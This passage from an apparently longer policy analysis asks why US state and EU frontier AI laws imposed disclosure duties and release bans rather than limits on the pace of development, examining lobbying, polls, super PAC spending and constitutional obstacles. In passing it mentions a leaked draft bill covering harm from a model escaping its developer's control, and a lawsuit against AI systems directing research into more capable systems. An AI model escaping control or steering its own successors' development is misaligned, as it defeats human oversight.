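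The two disagree about whether AI development could restart, and there is no close historical parallel to settle the question. But the argument about investment is a better objection to a full stop than to most pace limits. Under Larsen and Dean's cap, a company would move computing power from research to paying customers, so its revenue might rise. Under Amodei's waiting period, it could sell each new model while its own researchers waited to use it. Slower progress could disappoint investors, but they would still have a growing business to invest in.

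### Whether the proposals serve the companies

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed Amodei's September plan when other technology executives backed it. He has an obvious interest, because Nvidia sells the chips that a compute cap would ration. Anthropic and OpenAI have interests too, and some critics think the talk of slowing down serves those interests.

*Scientific American* noted that Anthropic had made an earlier call for a pause just days after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public. The magazine added that such warnings can look to sceptics like a business strategy that draws regulators' scrutiny to the frontier while Anthropic keeps racing towards it. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, accused the big AI companies of jumping on a recursive self-improvement "hype train". Investors did not treat Amodei's November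 essay as bad news, and Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to Parekh.

A rise in the share price doesn't show that the warnings are insincere, and Anthropic gave up at least six weeks on its next model. Whether a law would favour the leaders depends on how legislators wrote it. If every company could use up to 15% of its compute for capabilities research, the company with the most chips would still do the most research, and smaller competitors would struggle to catch up. A rule that applied only to companies at the frontier, as Amodei proposes, would slow the leaders and let others catch up.

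Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and that regulation could change companies' incentives. He objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when the proposal comes from the company currently winning the race. In his view, Amodei's writing should be taken seriously only as a reason to stop entrusting Amodei with so much power. This objection is strong against a 14-day wait that Anthropic can drop whenever it likes and against thresholds that OpenAI and its rivals would agree among themselves, but much weaker against a statutory wait that a public agency sets and enforces.

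## Industry lobbying as an explanation

The case that lobbying explains these laws starts with the companies' motive. A pace limit would cost the leading developers more than any other kind of rule, because a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars training a model needs to sell it before a rival sells a better one. These companies know more about frontier models than legislators do, and they can afford lobbyists and campaign advertising. In Brussels, Sacramento and Albany, lawmakers weakened their bills after companies objected. The surviving duties resemble what the same companies had already promised to do. No legislature has slowed AI development, although most Americans tell pollsters that it is moving too fast.

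All of this is true, but it explains the loss of some rules much better than the absence of others.

### What the drafts contained

If lobbyists got pace limits removed from these laws, at least one earlier draft should have contained such a limit. The table compares the first and last drafts of each law, using the first full draft, from May 2026, for Illinois.

| Law | Strictest rule in the first draft | Strictest rule in the final text | Pace limit in any draft |
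|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | None for general-purpose models | Duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks | No |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Ban on starting a training run that posed an unreasonable risk | Conditional release ban | No |
| SB 53 | Whistleblower protection | Duty to publish and follow a safety framework | No |
| RAISE Act | Conditional release ban, with a yearly third-party audit | Duty to publish and follow a safety framework | No |
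| SB 315 | Yearly third-party audit | Yearly third-party audit | No |

None of these bills contained a limit on pace when it was published, so lobbyists cannot have removed one afterward. SB 1047's training ban came closest to such a limit, but it was a safety minimum.

Industry lobbying may well have removed release bans and audits. New York is the clearest case, since Hochul struck out the release ban after trade groups objected to such rules. California's SB 53, which lost its audits late in the session, is nearly as clear. GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* describes a "massive outpouring of late-session lobbying dollars" and lists Meta and OpenAI among the bill's most vocal opponents. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also reports that the law emerged weaker after the technology industry lobbied. GovTech doesn't connect the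 money to any particular amendment, but the timing is what one would expect if lobbying had removed the audits.

The opponents' arguments were not mainly about speed, though. Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, told Reuters that the biggest danger of SB 53 was the precedent of states taking the lead, which could leave start-ups with 50 sets of rules. Companies could raise that objection to any state law, however mild.

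Lobbying also failed more often than this explanation implies. SB 53 and the EU's rules for general-purpose models both ended up stricter than their first drafts, which imposed almost no requirements on frontier developers. SB 1047 faced the most intense lobbying campaign of the five but kept its release ban until Newsom vetoed the bill. Illinois kept its audit requirement although several trade groups objected.

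### Lobbying before the first draft

A defender of the explanation can reply that lobbying may work best before anyone drafts a bill, by convincing sponsors that some ideas are not worth proposing, and that the table would not show this influence.

Researchers who study regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation towards its own interests, take lobbying seriously as an explanation. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for their 2024 paper on the United States, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* Fifteen of the experts named agenda-setting as a way the industry exerts influence, and 13 named direct advocacy. The experts worried most that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation or regulation with the wrong priorities. The interviews are good evidence of what informed people suspect, but they cannot show how different the bills would have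 been without the industry's influence.

The history of these laws shows signs of such influence on three of their backers, who did not need a lobbyist to tell them what would fail. Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the Assembly, showed leading AI companies two drafts before introducing the bill, and the table would not include any rule he dropped at that stage. Wiener wrote SB 53 after losing a stricter bill. Amodei has admitted that Anthropic backed transparency laws partly because they seemed to be all that was possible.

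But legislators did know about the idea of a pace limit. The members of the European Parliament who replied to the 2023 pause letter still chose safety duties. The Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, was itself asking for safety duties in Brussels, where it campaigned for the AI Act to cover general-purpose models.

SB 1047 also fits the lobbying explanation poorly. Wiener's first draft would have made some training runs illegal, which companies were bound to oppose. He would hardly have started there if he had written the bill out of fear of the industry. The advocacy groups that sponsored it had no models to sell. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the professors who wrote in support of the bill, had signed the pause letter a year earlier. They called SB 1047 the "bare minimum", which suggests that they wanted more and had settled for what might pass. But they were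 asking for the bill's safety tests and duty of care, and there is no sign that they had pressed Wiener for a compute cap and been refused.

The theory also doesn't easily explain why proposals for pace limits multiplied after the incidents of summer 2026, as the industry's campaign funds grew. If industry pressure were keeping such limits off the agenda, proposals should have become rarer. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, with 20-year prison sentences for developers who ignore the rules. His ban would cap capability itself, and he proposed it when AI companies and their investors had more money in politics than ever.

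Anticipated industry opposition plausibly explains why SB 53 is mild. It is a much weaker explanation for the European Parliament's choices in 2023 or Wiener's in early 2024, when the sponsors were willing to provoke the companies but still wrote rules about risk rather than pace.

### What the companies had already promised

Critics also charge that these laws merely codify what developers were already doing. The best evidence is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI. Each promised to publish a safety framework, define the level at which a severe risk from its models would become intolerable, and explain how it would keep risks below that level.

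SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 all require companies to publish a framework roughly along these lines, so the charge is largely fair. A company that had kept its Seoul commitments would already have written much of what California requires.

But the laws don't copy all of the commitments. The companies also promised, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. On paper this goes further than a conditional release ban, because it also covers development. None of the three state laws requires such a promise. The developer in the earlier example could publish a framework with no stopping point and still comply with SB 53, although it would break its word if it had signed in Seoul. The EU's Code of Practice comes closer, since its signatories must not proceed while they judge a risk unacceptable.

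Lobbying could account for this gap. A company loses little by promising to stop at a point it chooses and can later move, but it loses much more if a court can enforce the promise. But the laws also added provisions that the commitments lacked, such as deadlines for reporting incidents and fines for false statements. They also made the frameworks enforceable, which can be uncomfortable for a developer, as OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project over its own wording shows.

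Wiener introduced SB 1047 three months before companies made their voluntary promises at the Seoul summit, and EU negotiators had agreed on duties for systemic-risk models in December 2023. The laws and the promises grew out of the same discussions among companies, governments and safety researchers, and it isn't obvious which was based on the other. Companies helped shape the idea of a safety framework, which is a form of influence, but many people who wanted stricter laws were promoting the same idea.

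### What the companies spent

Disclosed lobbying spending is large, but little of it can be tied to a particular bill. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory put the digital industry's lobbying in Brussels at €113 million a year in 2023, when Parliament was amending the AI Act, but that figure covers every subject from privacy to competition law. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on US federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. In Albany, one campaign group backed by Andreessen Horowitz spent at least $300,000 against AI regulation in 2025.

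Election spending soon far exceeded these sums. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on American elections), launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million (Gage, 2026, *The AI factions*). GZERO Media put the total raised at $125 million.

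By the time this fund launched in August 2025, the EU had adopted its Act, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, and New York's legislature had passed the RAISE bill. None of the three measures contained a pace limit, and the fund cannot account for that. It might have influenced SB 53's September amendments or Hochul's December rewrite of RAISE, but both concerned safety minimums.

Industry lobbying touched a frontier AI law most directly in the campaign against Bores. In November 2025, weeks before Hochul proposed her rewrite, CNBC reported that Leading the Future would target his run for Congress in Manhattan. Andrews quotes the group calling his original bill an example of laws that "would slow American progress", so the industry's campaigners were evidently willing to describe a safety minimum as a restraint on pace.

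Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores in the June 2026 Democratic primary. Public First, a rival network with heavy backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million to support him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that Lasher had also supported the RAISE Act, and that Brad Carson, who runs Public First, told its reporters "We win either way" before the vote.

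Bores had warned that the spending would deter other lawmakers, but any such effect is hard to find. In May 2026, weeks before the primary, the Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously and Gounardes introduced his bills to strengthen New York's law. The spending may still have led some legislators not to write bills, but nobody keeps a record of those decisions.

The November midterms went badly for Leading the Future. It spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Gage counts three competitive general-election races that the network entered, all of which it lost. The Democrats backed by Public First won, including Scott Wiener, the author of both SB 1047 and SB 53, who will represent San Francisco in Congress. Most of the Republicans it backed lost. Democrats gained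 more than 40 House seats, so AI money probably had little to do with most of these results. Wiener's district was safely Democratic, but writing the strictest frontier AI bill in the country hadn't ended his career.

The safety side also had more to spend. Gage, using federal records up to 6 November, counts $27.9 million from the industry's super PACs and $44.4 million from groups favouring stricter rules. Stan cites another tracker's total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate races. Neither count supports the claim that a rich industry faced critics with no money, at least in 2026. In October, even Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

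In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects members of Congress to fear the industry's super PACs less. He predicts a law that sets tough safety minimums, with testing and approval required for the most powerful models. He thinks a moratorium on data centers, which could limit compute, may also be on the table, but treats it as a more distant possibility. So even an observer who thinks the industry has lost much of its power over Congress mostly expects stricter safety minimums.

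### Developers on both sides

AI companies have been divided over safety minimums since 2024, though the lobbying explanation often treats the industry as a single interest. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's non-profit arm, while OpenAI's president helped fund Public First's opponent. Meta fought SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but later testified for SB 315.

The individuals are not consistent either. Brockman paid for campaigns against the politicians who wrote safety laws, and in November 2026 he co-signed OpenAI's essay calling for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Leading the Future says it supports regulation as long as Congress takes the lead, and it accepted the RAISE Act after Hochul weakened it. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, told Brown and colleagues that he backed Bores because of OpenAI's "threats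 to make examples of candidates". A company that likes its own safety rules may want them imposed on its competitors, so Anthropic's support for regulation doesn't prove it is disinterested.

In October 2026, *Politico* published a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been privately circulating in Congress. A month earlier, Amodei had publicly called for frontier AI development to slow down. In *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and involved either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

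The procedure is as demanding as the definition. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court in Washington and prove its case. Hashim (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would owe no deference to the department or the independent evaluators. The judge would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had worked on SB 1047, pointed out that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

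New York's June 2025 bill would have made the developer in the earlier example hold back a model that helped novices with pathogens. Under the leaked draft, the developer could release the same model unless officials persuaded a judge that mass casualties were imminent, which would be difficult before anyone had tried to misuse the model.

Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan House bill from Obernolte and Trahan. Both would require outside evaluators and override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The draft would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim says the draft has better provisions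 than the FRONTIER Act on company security and the risks of automated AI research.

Anthropic said the draft reflected a policy framework it had promoted since June, and it promised to rewrite the wording on preemption, which it called "not precise enough". Hashim thinks the company was protecting its business after the executive branch had targeted it. That concern is legitimate, because a government that can block models at will could punish a developer it dislikes. A clearer standard and a quick appeal would address it with less risk to the public. Amodei's November outline was considerably stricter. The backlash may have contributed, though the company had other reasons to toughen its position.

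The draft supports a limited version of the lobbying explanation. Even the developer most closely associated with pacing proposed statutory language for a release ban that officials could seldom use. Legislators who depend on companies for bill text will probably get weak safety minimums.

### What voters want

Polls are the best argument that something has kept the law from reflecting public opinion. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it too slow. In a YouGov (2026) poll conducted around the end of May, 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents said AI was advancing too quickly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026)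 reports that 64% held that view in an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC.

Politicians have less reason to offer what a majority wants, even one this large and bipartisan, when people hold the view without voting on it. An NBC exit poll, which Gage cites, found that 56% of midterm voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. That figure is hard to interpret because the question combined the two, so a voter worried about an electricity bill would give the same answer as one worried about extinction. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (*Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, 2026) also think AI mattered mostly through other issues, such as the economy and anger about corruption.

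Voters' priorities explain these laws better than their views on speed do. In the Associated Press poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. A politician could address the concern about control with a kill switch or an audit, and the concern about workers with retraining or unemployment benefits, without limiting the pace of development.

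Local worries are more concrete. In a *Politico* poll summarised in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% blackouts and 21% job losses. Support for a new data center nearby fell from 37% to 23% if it added $5 to the monthly energy bill.

Pollsters have occasionally come closer to asking about a limit. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between developing AI carefully to manage its risks and advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries such as China, and 8 in 10 chose care. But either a law like SB 53 or a compute cap would fit that answer. The same voters split almost evenly over whether the technology industry, state governments or Congress should oversee AI. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported in October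 2026 on a study in which more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. This is the nearest thing to public support for a limit on capability, and it came after California, New York and Illinois had enacted their laws.

Lori Trahan, the Democratic co-author of the FRONTIER Act, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that voters backed guardrails in the midterms and that her party cannot wait until 2028 to deliver them. An industry lobbyist would probably object to her bill, but it might satisfy a voter who told a pollster that AI was moving too fast.

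## Legal feasibility as an explanation

A legislature needs the legal power to limit the pace of AI development, regardless of lobbying. American states have less of that power than Congress or the EU. A federal court can strike down a state law that violates free speech or places too heavy a burden on trade between states, and Congress can override a state law at any time.

### Trade between the states

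The US Constitution gives Congress authority over commerce among the states, and the Supreme Court has long inferred from this a limit on state laws, known as the dormant Commerce Clause. A state may not favour its own businesses over outsiders. According to Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States*, none of the significant state AI laws does so, so a challenger would have to prove an undue burden instead. The usual test comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a 1970 case in which the Court struck down an Arizona order that would have forced a grower to pack its cantaloupes inside the state. An even-handed law fails the test only if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits".

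The leading recent case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), concerned a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in inhumane conditions, including pigs raised in other states. According to *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, the producers argued that the law imposed substantial new costs outside California and that those costs outweighed its benefits to Californians. The Court unanimously rejected the first argument but was divided when it rejected the second, known as a *Pike* claim. Four justices wanted a lower court to reconsider that claim, as the Federalist Society notes. Chief Justice Roberts also pointed out that a majority still thought courts could weigh the burdens of laws that treat in-state and out-of-state businesses alike, according to Paul Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That California Pork Regulations Do Not Violate the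 Dormant Commerce Clause*. A state could therefore still lose a future case on different facts.

A disclosure duty should pass the *Pike* test easily, because a developer can write one safety framework and publish it for every state. A release ban burdens the developer more, but the developer can comply by withholding the model from users in that state. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* argues that this ability matters greatly. A federal court once struck down a New York law on adult material online because publishers could not tell which readers were in New York. Websites can now locate their users and change what they offer in each state. A developer that publishes open weights cannot withhold them from particular states, so it would have a stronger claim against a release ban than a company that runs its model on its own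 servers.

A compute cap is harder to defend. A state could forbid training runs above 10^26 operations within its borders, but the developer in the earlier example would then rent chips in Texas. Californians would face the same risks from the finished model, so a court would find little local benefit to weigh against the burden. The state could instead forbid the sale of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, wherever it was trained. This closely resembles the pork law, which also regulated sales in order to change how producers elsewhere worked.

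But a developer cannot split a training run the way a farmer can raise some pigs to California's standard and sell the rest in other states. Under a state's compute cap, it would have to give up that state's customers, sell them an older model or obey the cap everywhere. If California, New York and Illinois adopted the same cap, it would come close to being a national rule because those states make up so much of the American AI market. The Harvard essay defends existing state AI laws partly because they do not force a uniform design on the whole country, and much of that defence would not apply to a compute cap.

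Critics of state regulation think even the milder bills go too far. Writing for Andreessen Horowitz, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that Congress should govern the national AI market, while states should police harmful uses within their borders. R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* maintains that AI involves interstate commerce and speech far more than pork, the product at issue in *Ross*. But under *Ross*, a large effect on a national market is not enough to invalidate a state law. These arguments look weak against a duty to publish a document, but considerably stronger against a cap on pace.

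### Free speech

Disclosure duties carry a legal risk that release bans and caps mostly avoid. When a law makes a company publish something, it compels speech, and the First Amendment limits how far it can go. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards that a court might apply:

- *Strict scrutiny* requires the government to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws survive it.
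- The *Central Hudson* test, for commercial speech, requires a substantial interest, a law that directly advances it, and no more regulation than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test, also for commercial speech, allows compelled disclosures that are factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest, and not unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws survive it.

Courts used to apply *Zauderer* to most factual disclosures by businesses. Its scope became less certain in 2018, when the Supreme Court struck down a California law on notices in crisis pregnancy centres, partly because abortion is a controversial topic. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, later blocked two state laws, one requiring social media companies to report on how they moderated certain kinds of content and the other requiring online services to report on the risks their products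 posed to children. Courts have also rejected cancer warnings for two chemicals because scientists disagreed about the danger. That is an unfavourable precedent for laws about catastrophic AI risk, on which experts disagree at least as much.

Some of SB 53's duties are more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than others. A list of the languages a model supports is plainly factual. The framework describes the developer's own practices, and the Ninth Circuit suggested in the social media case that a state could require a company to disclose its existing policies. The summaries of catastrophic risk are the most vulnerable because they require a developer to judge how dangerous its product is, much as the children's law did. California could reply that the summaries concern a machine's behaviour rather than other people's speech. The law also leaves developers free to reach their own conclusions.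 The law firm Akerman compares Illinois's similar law to securities regulation, which makes companies disclose information and lets the public judge it.

No court has settled this for frontier models, but a case about another disclosure law may help. California's AB 2013 requires AI developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. xAI sued, claiming that the law compelled its speech and violated the Fifth Amendment by exposing its trade secrets (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law, but he applied the *Central Hudson* test instead of the more lenient one and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". On 18 November xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse his decision, and the court had not published a ruling ten days later (Popular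 AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). A ruling against AB 2013 would not automatically invalidate SB 53, which lets developers withhold trade secrets, but it would encourage a legal challenge to SB 53.

Release bans raise a different free-speech argument, that computer code is speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. Model weights fit the second case better, since almost nobody can read them for ideas. A ban on publishing weights would still invite a serious challenge, because it would stop someone from publishing information.

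The closest recent case to a state ban on an AI product comes from Minnesota, which prohibits companies from letting users create fake nude images of identifiable people. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that penalties reach $500,000 and that, according to xAI, a company can be liable even if it did not know what a user was doing. xAI sued on free-speech grounds and lost its first request for an injunction. In October the federal appeals court in St. Louis put the law on hold while the case continues (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). The order did not decide whether the law is constitutional. Minnesota's law also targets particular images, which makes it easier to attack as censorship than a ban on models that help people build weapons.

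A compute cap has the least to do with speech. It restricts how long a company may run its chips, regardless of what the model would output. A developer could argue that computation is to an AI company what paper and ink are to a newspaper, and that the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink in 1983. But that tax singled out the press, and a state could defend a cap as protection against a physical danger. Fear of a First Amendment challenge therefore cannot explain why legislators preferred disclosure duties to caps, because disclosure duties were more vulnerable to such a challenge.

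### The federal order and the first lawsuits

Preemption requires a valid federal law, and Congress has not enacted one for frontier AI. President Trump tried to restrain the states anyway with an executive order in December 2025, Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order uses several kinds of pressure:

- The attorney general must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.
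- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and states on the list can lose some federal broadband money.
- Other agencies must consider whether they can attach similar conditions to their grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.

The order specifically requires the Commerce Department's list to include state laws that may compel developers to report information in a way that violates the Constitution. It also directs the president's advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress that leaves alone state laws on "AI compute and data center infrastructure", apart from general permitting reforms. A state could hardly rely on that exception to defend a cap on training, because such a cap concerns what a developer does with its chips. Still, the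 administration proposed to spare local limits on data centers while threatening laws that require developers to publish information.

An executive order cannot displace a state law by itself. The Harvard essay explains that the president may enforce federal statutes but cannot create preemption where Congress has not acted. Conditions on grants also need authority from Congress. The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), the January memorandum that created the task force, lists burdens on interstate commerce and conflicts with existing federal rules as grounds for its suits. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* notes that the task force changes nothing until the government brings a case and a court grants an injunction.

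The department's first target was Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", the only state law that the order mentioned (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). In April, the department joined a suit by xAI. It argued that Colorado violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparities while permitting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI while the court considered the company's request for an injunction (Jenner & Block, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). By July the state had repealed the law (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026). The repeal may have had other causes, but a lawsuit can pressure a state long before a judge rules.

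In August the department also filed a statement in the Minnesota case, taking no position on the injunction but warning that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. None of xAI's suits in California, Colorado and Minnesota concerns a frontier AI law, and the equal-protection argument against Colorado would not work against SB 53, which does not deal with discrimination.

The order came too late to have kept pace limits out of most state bills. California's governor had already vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53. In New York, Hochul sent legislators her rewrite of the RAISE Act two days before Trump signed the order, although she may have known it was coming. Only Illinois wrote its law afterwards, and it added an audit requirement. State legislators already had reason to worry about preemption before the order, because Congress had considered a ten-year freeze on state AI laws until the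 Senate rejected it 99 to 1 in July 2025.

### Clauses that accept federal standards

California, New York and Illinois prepared for a future federal law by allowing some federal standards to replace their own. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains the procedure. A state agency identifies a federal rule that is substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer can then file a declaration that it will follow the federal rule, and the state treats the developer as compliant as long as it follows that rule. A developer that files and then breaks the federal rule also breaks state law.

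In California and New York, the clause covers only critical safety incident reports. In Illinois, it also covers safety frameworks and third-party audits. Morrison Foerster thinks these clauses could make a court less likely to find that a future federal law implicitly preempts the state laws. They would not help if Congress expressly preempted the laws, as a June 2026 House draft would do by barring states from "targeting the development of AI models" for three years (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*).

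A state can agree to accept a federal incident report in place of its own, because both governments can ask for the same report. It would struggle to write a similar clause for a compute cap, because if Congress set no cap, there would be no equivalent federal rule to accept. If Congress instead licensed a model that the state prohibited, a court would probably have to choose between the two laws.

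States have occasionally stopped a technology and won in court. In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste permanently. Congress had reserved nuclear safety for the federal government, but the Supreme Court upheld the ban in 1983 because it accepted that California was worried about the cost of the waste. The ban worked much like a capability threshold, since building could resume once a specified safeguard existed. But the ban controlled construction within California, and companies would mostly respond to a similar state ban on training runs by moving them to other states.

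Legal obstacles are therefore a strong explanation for why states did not limit pace. A cap would have been the hardest measure to defend against an interstate commerce challenge, and a developer could have escaped the most defensible version by moving its chips out of state. There is much less evidence that lawmakers considered these problems. Newsom cited no legal obstacle in his veto message, and both Wiener and Bores were willing to propose release bans that a company might have challenged.

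A court could also impose a pace limit without a new law. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that the suit by Public Citizen and others seeks to bar the development or deployment of more capable systems and to stop AI systems from directing research into them. The developers would raise most of the same constitutional objections to such an order as they could have raised to a statute.

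### What Congress could enact

Congress need not avoid burdening interstate commerce, because the Constitution gives it the power to regulate that commerce. It already uses this power to slow other dangerous technologies. A company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Research can be delayed too, because a company that applies to test an experimental drug on people must normally wait 30 days before it starts, unless the FDA clears the trial sooner.

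Nuclear licensing is a precedent for a cap. Operating a commercial reactor requires a federal licence, which sets a maximum power level, and the operator must get permission before exceeding it. Congress could create a similar licence for AI that capped the size of a developer's training runs. The developer in the example might have a licence for 10^26 operations and need an amendment for the 3 × 10^26 it planned.

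Neither comparison is perfect. Drug approval is mostly a safety minimum, since a company with good evidence can bring out as many drugs as it likes. A reactor's power limit is based on tested engineering, and nobody has comparable evidence about how much training compute is safe. These differences are reasons to doubt that a particular cap would be wise, but they don't prevent Congress from enacting one. The First Amendment would still apply to a federal law, but a developer would have no stronger claim against a federal cap than against a state one, and a mandatory disclosure would still be easier to challenge than a cap.

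A federal agency acting without a new statute could do far less. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide a question of vast economic and political importance. Two years later, it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. An agency that claimed an old law let it cap AI training would probably lose in court. President Biden's 2023 order was less open to legal challenge because it used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies, to collect reports on large models. In January 2025, the Commerce Department used its existing authority over trade to issue export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models. In May, before companies had to comply, it announced that it would withdraw them. The controls would have restricted where developers could send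 a model's weights, but developers could still have trained models of any size in the United States.

The lack of a statute is a good explanation for why no federal agency has limited the pace of AI development. But legal doubts do not explain why Congress has never passed one, since Congress has not enacted even a mild frontier AI law, and no one seriously disputes its authority to do so.

### What the EU's treaties allow

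The EU has only the powers that its treaties give it. It adopted the AI Act mainly under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows it to harmonise national laws so that its internal market works properly. The article does not give the EU a general power to regulate. In 2000 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a directive banning most tobacco advertising, because much of the ban did nothing to help goods or services move between countries.

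The same article has nonetheless been the legal basis for some strict laws. In 2004 the Court upheld an EU ban on selling a kind of oral tobacco, reasoning that member states were adopting different rules for it. The AI Act itself bans certain uses of AI outright. A ban on marketing models trained with more than a set amount of compute could be justified on the same grounds, especially if, for example, France and Spain were about to set different limits.

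A cap on training would be a bolder use of EU law, because it would apply before there was a product to sell. The EU's 2014 regulation on clinical trials is a useful precedent, however, since it rests partly on Article 114 and forbids researchers from starting a trial without authorization. Legislators therefore chose to exempt research from the AI Act, although the treaties did not require them to.

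Any cap would also have to satisfy the principle of proportionality, under which an EU law may not go further than its purpose requires. A developer would argue that testing and safeguards could achieve the same safety while restricting less of its freedom to do business and of scientific research, both of which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. This argument is serious against a permanent cap that ignored safeguards, but it would be weaker against a 90-day waiting period or a capability threshold that lifted when the developer met its conditions. In complex technical matters, the Court usually annuls a law as disproportionate only if it is manifestly inappropriate.

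The treaties also leave national security to the member states, and the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An EU cap would probably have to exempt a model that a government built for its own armed forces, but that exemption would not stop the EU from capping commercial developers. The Act already requires those developers to address risks such as models helping people make biological weapons, even though governments also treat such weapons as a security threat.

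The comparison with the EU weakens the legal explanation. Preemption does not threaten EU law, and the treaties probably allowed at least a waiting period, yet the EU did not enact a pace limit either.

### When companies agree to slow down

Some developers might prefer to slow down together without waiting for a law, but competition law makes this risky in both the US and Europe. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among rivals to delay their products is close to the kind of agreement it was written to stop.

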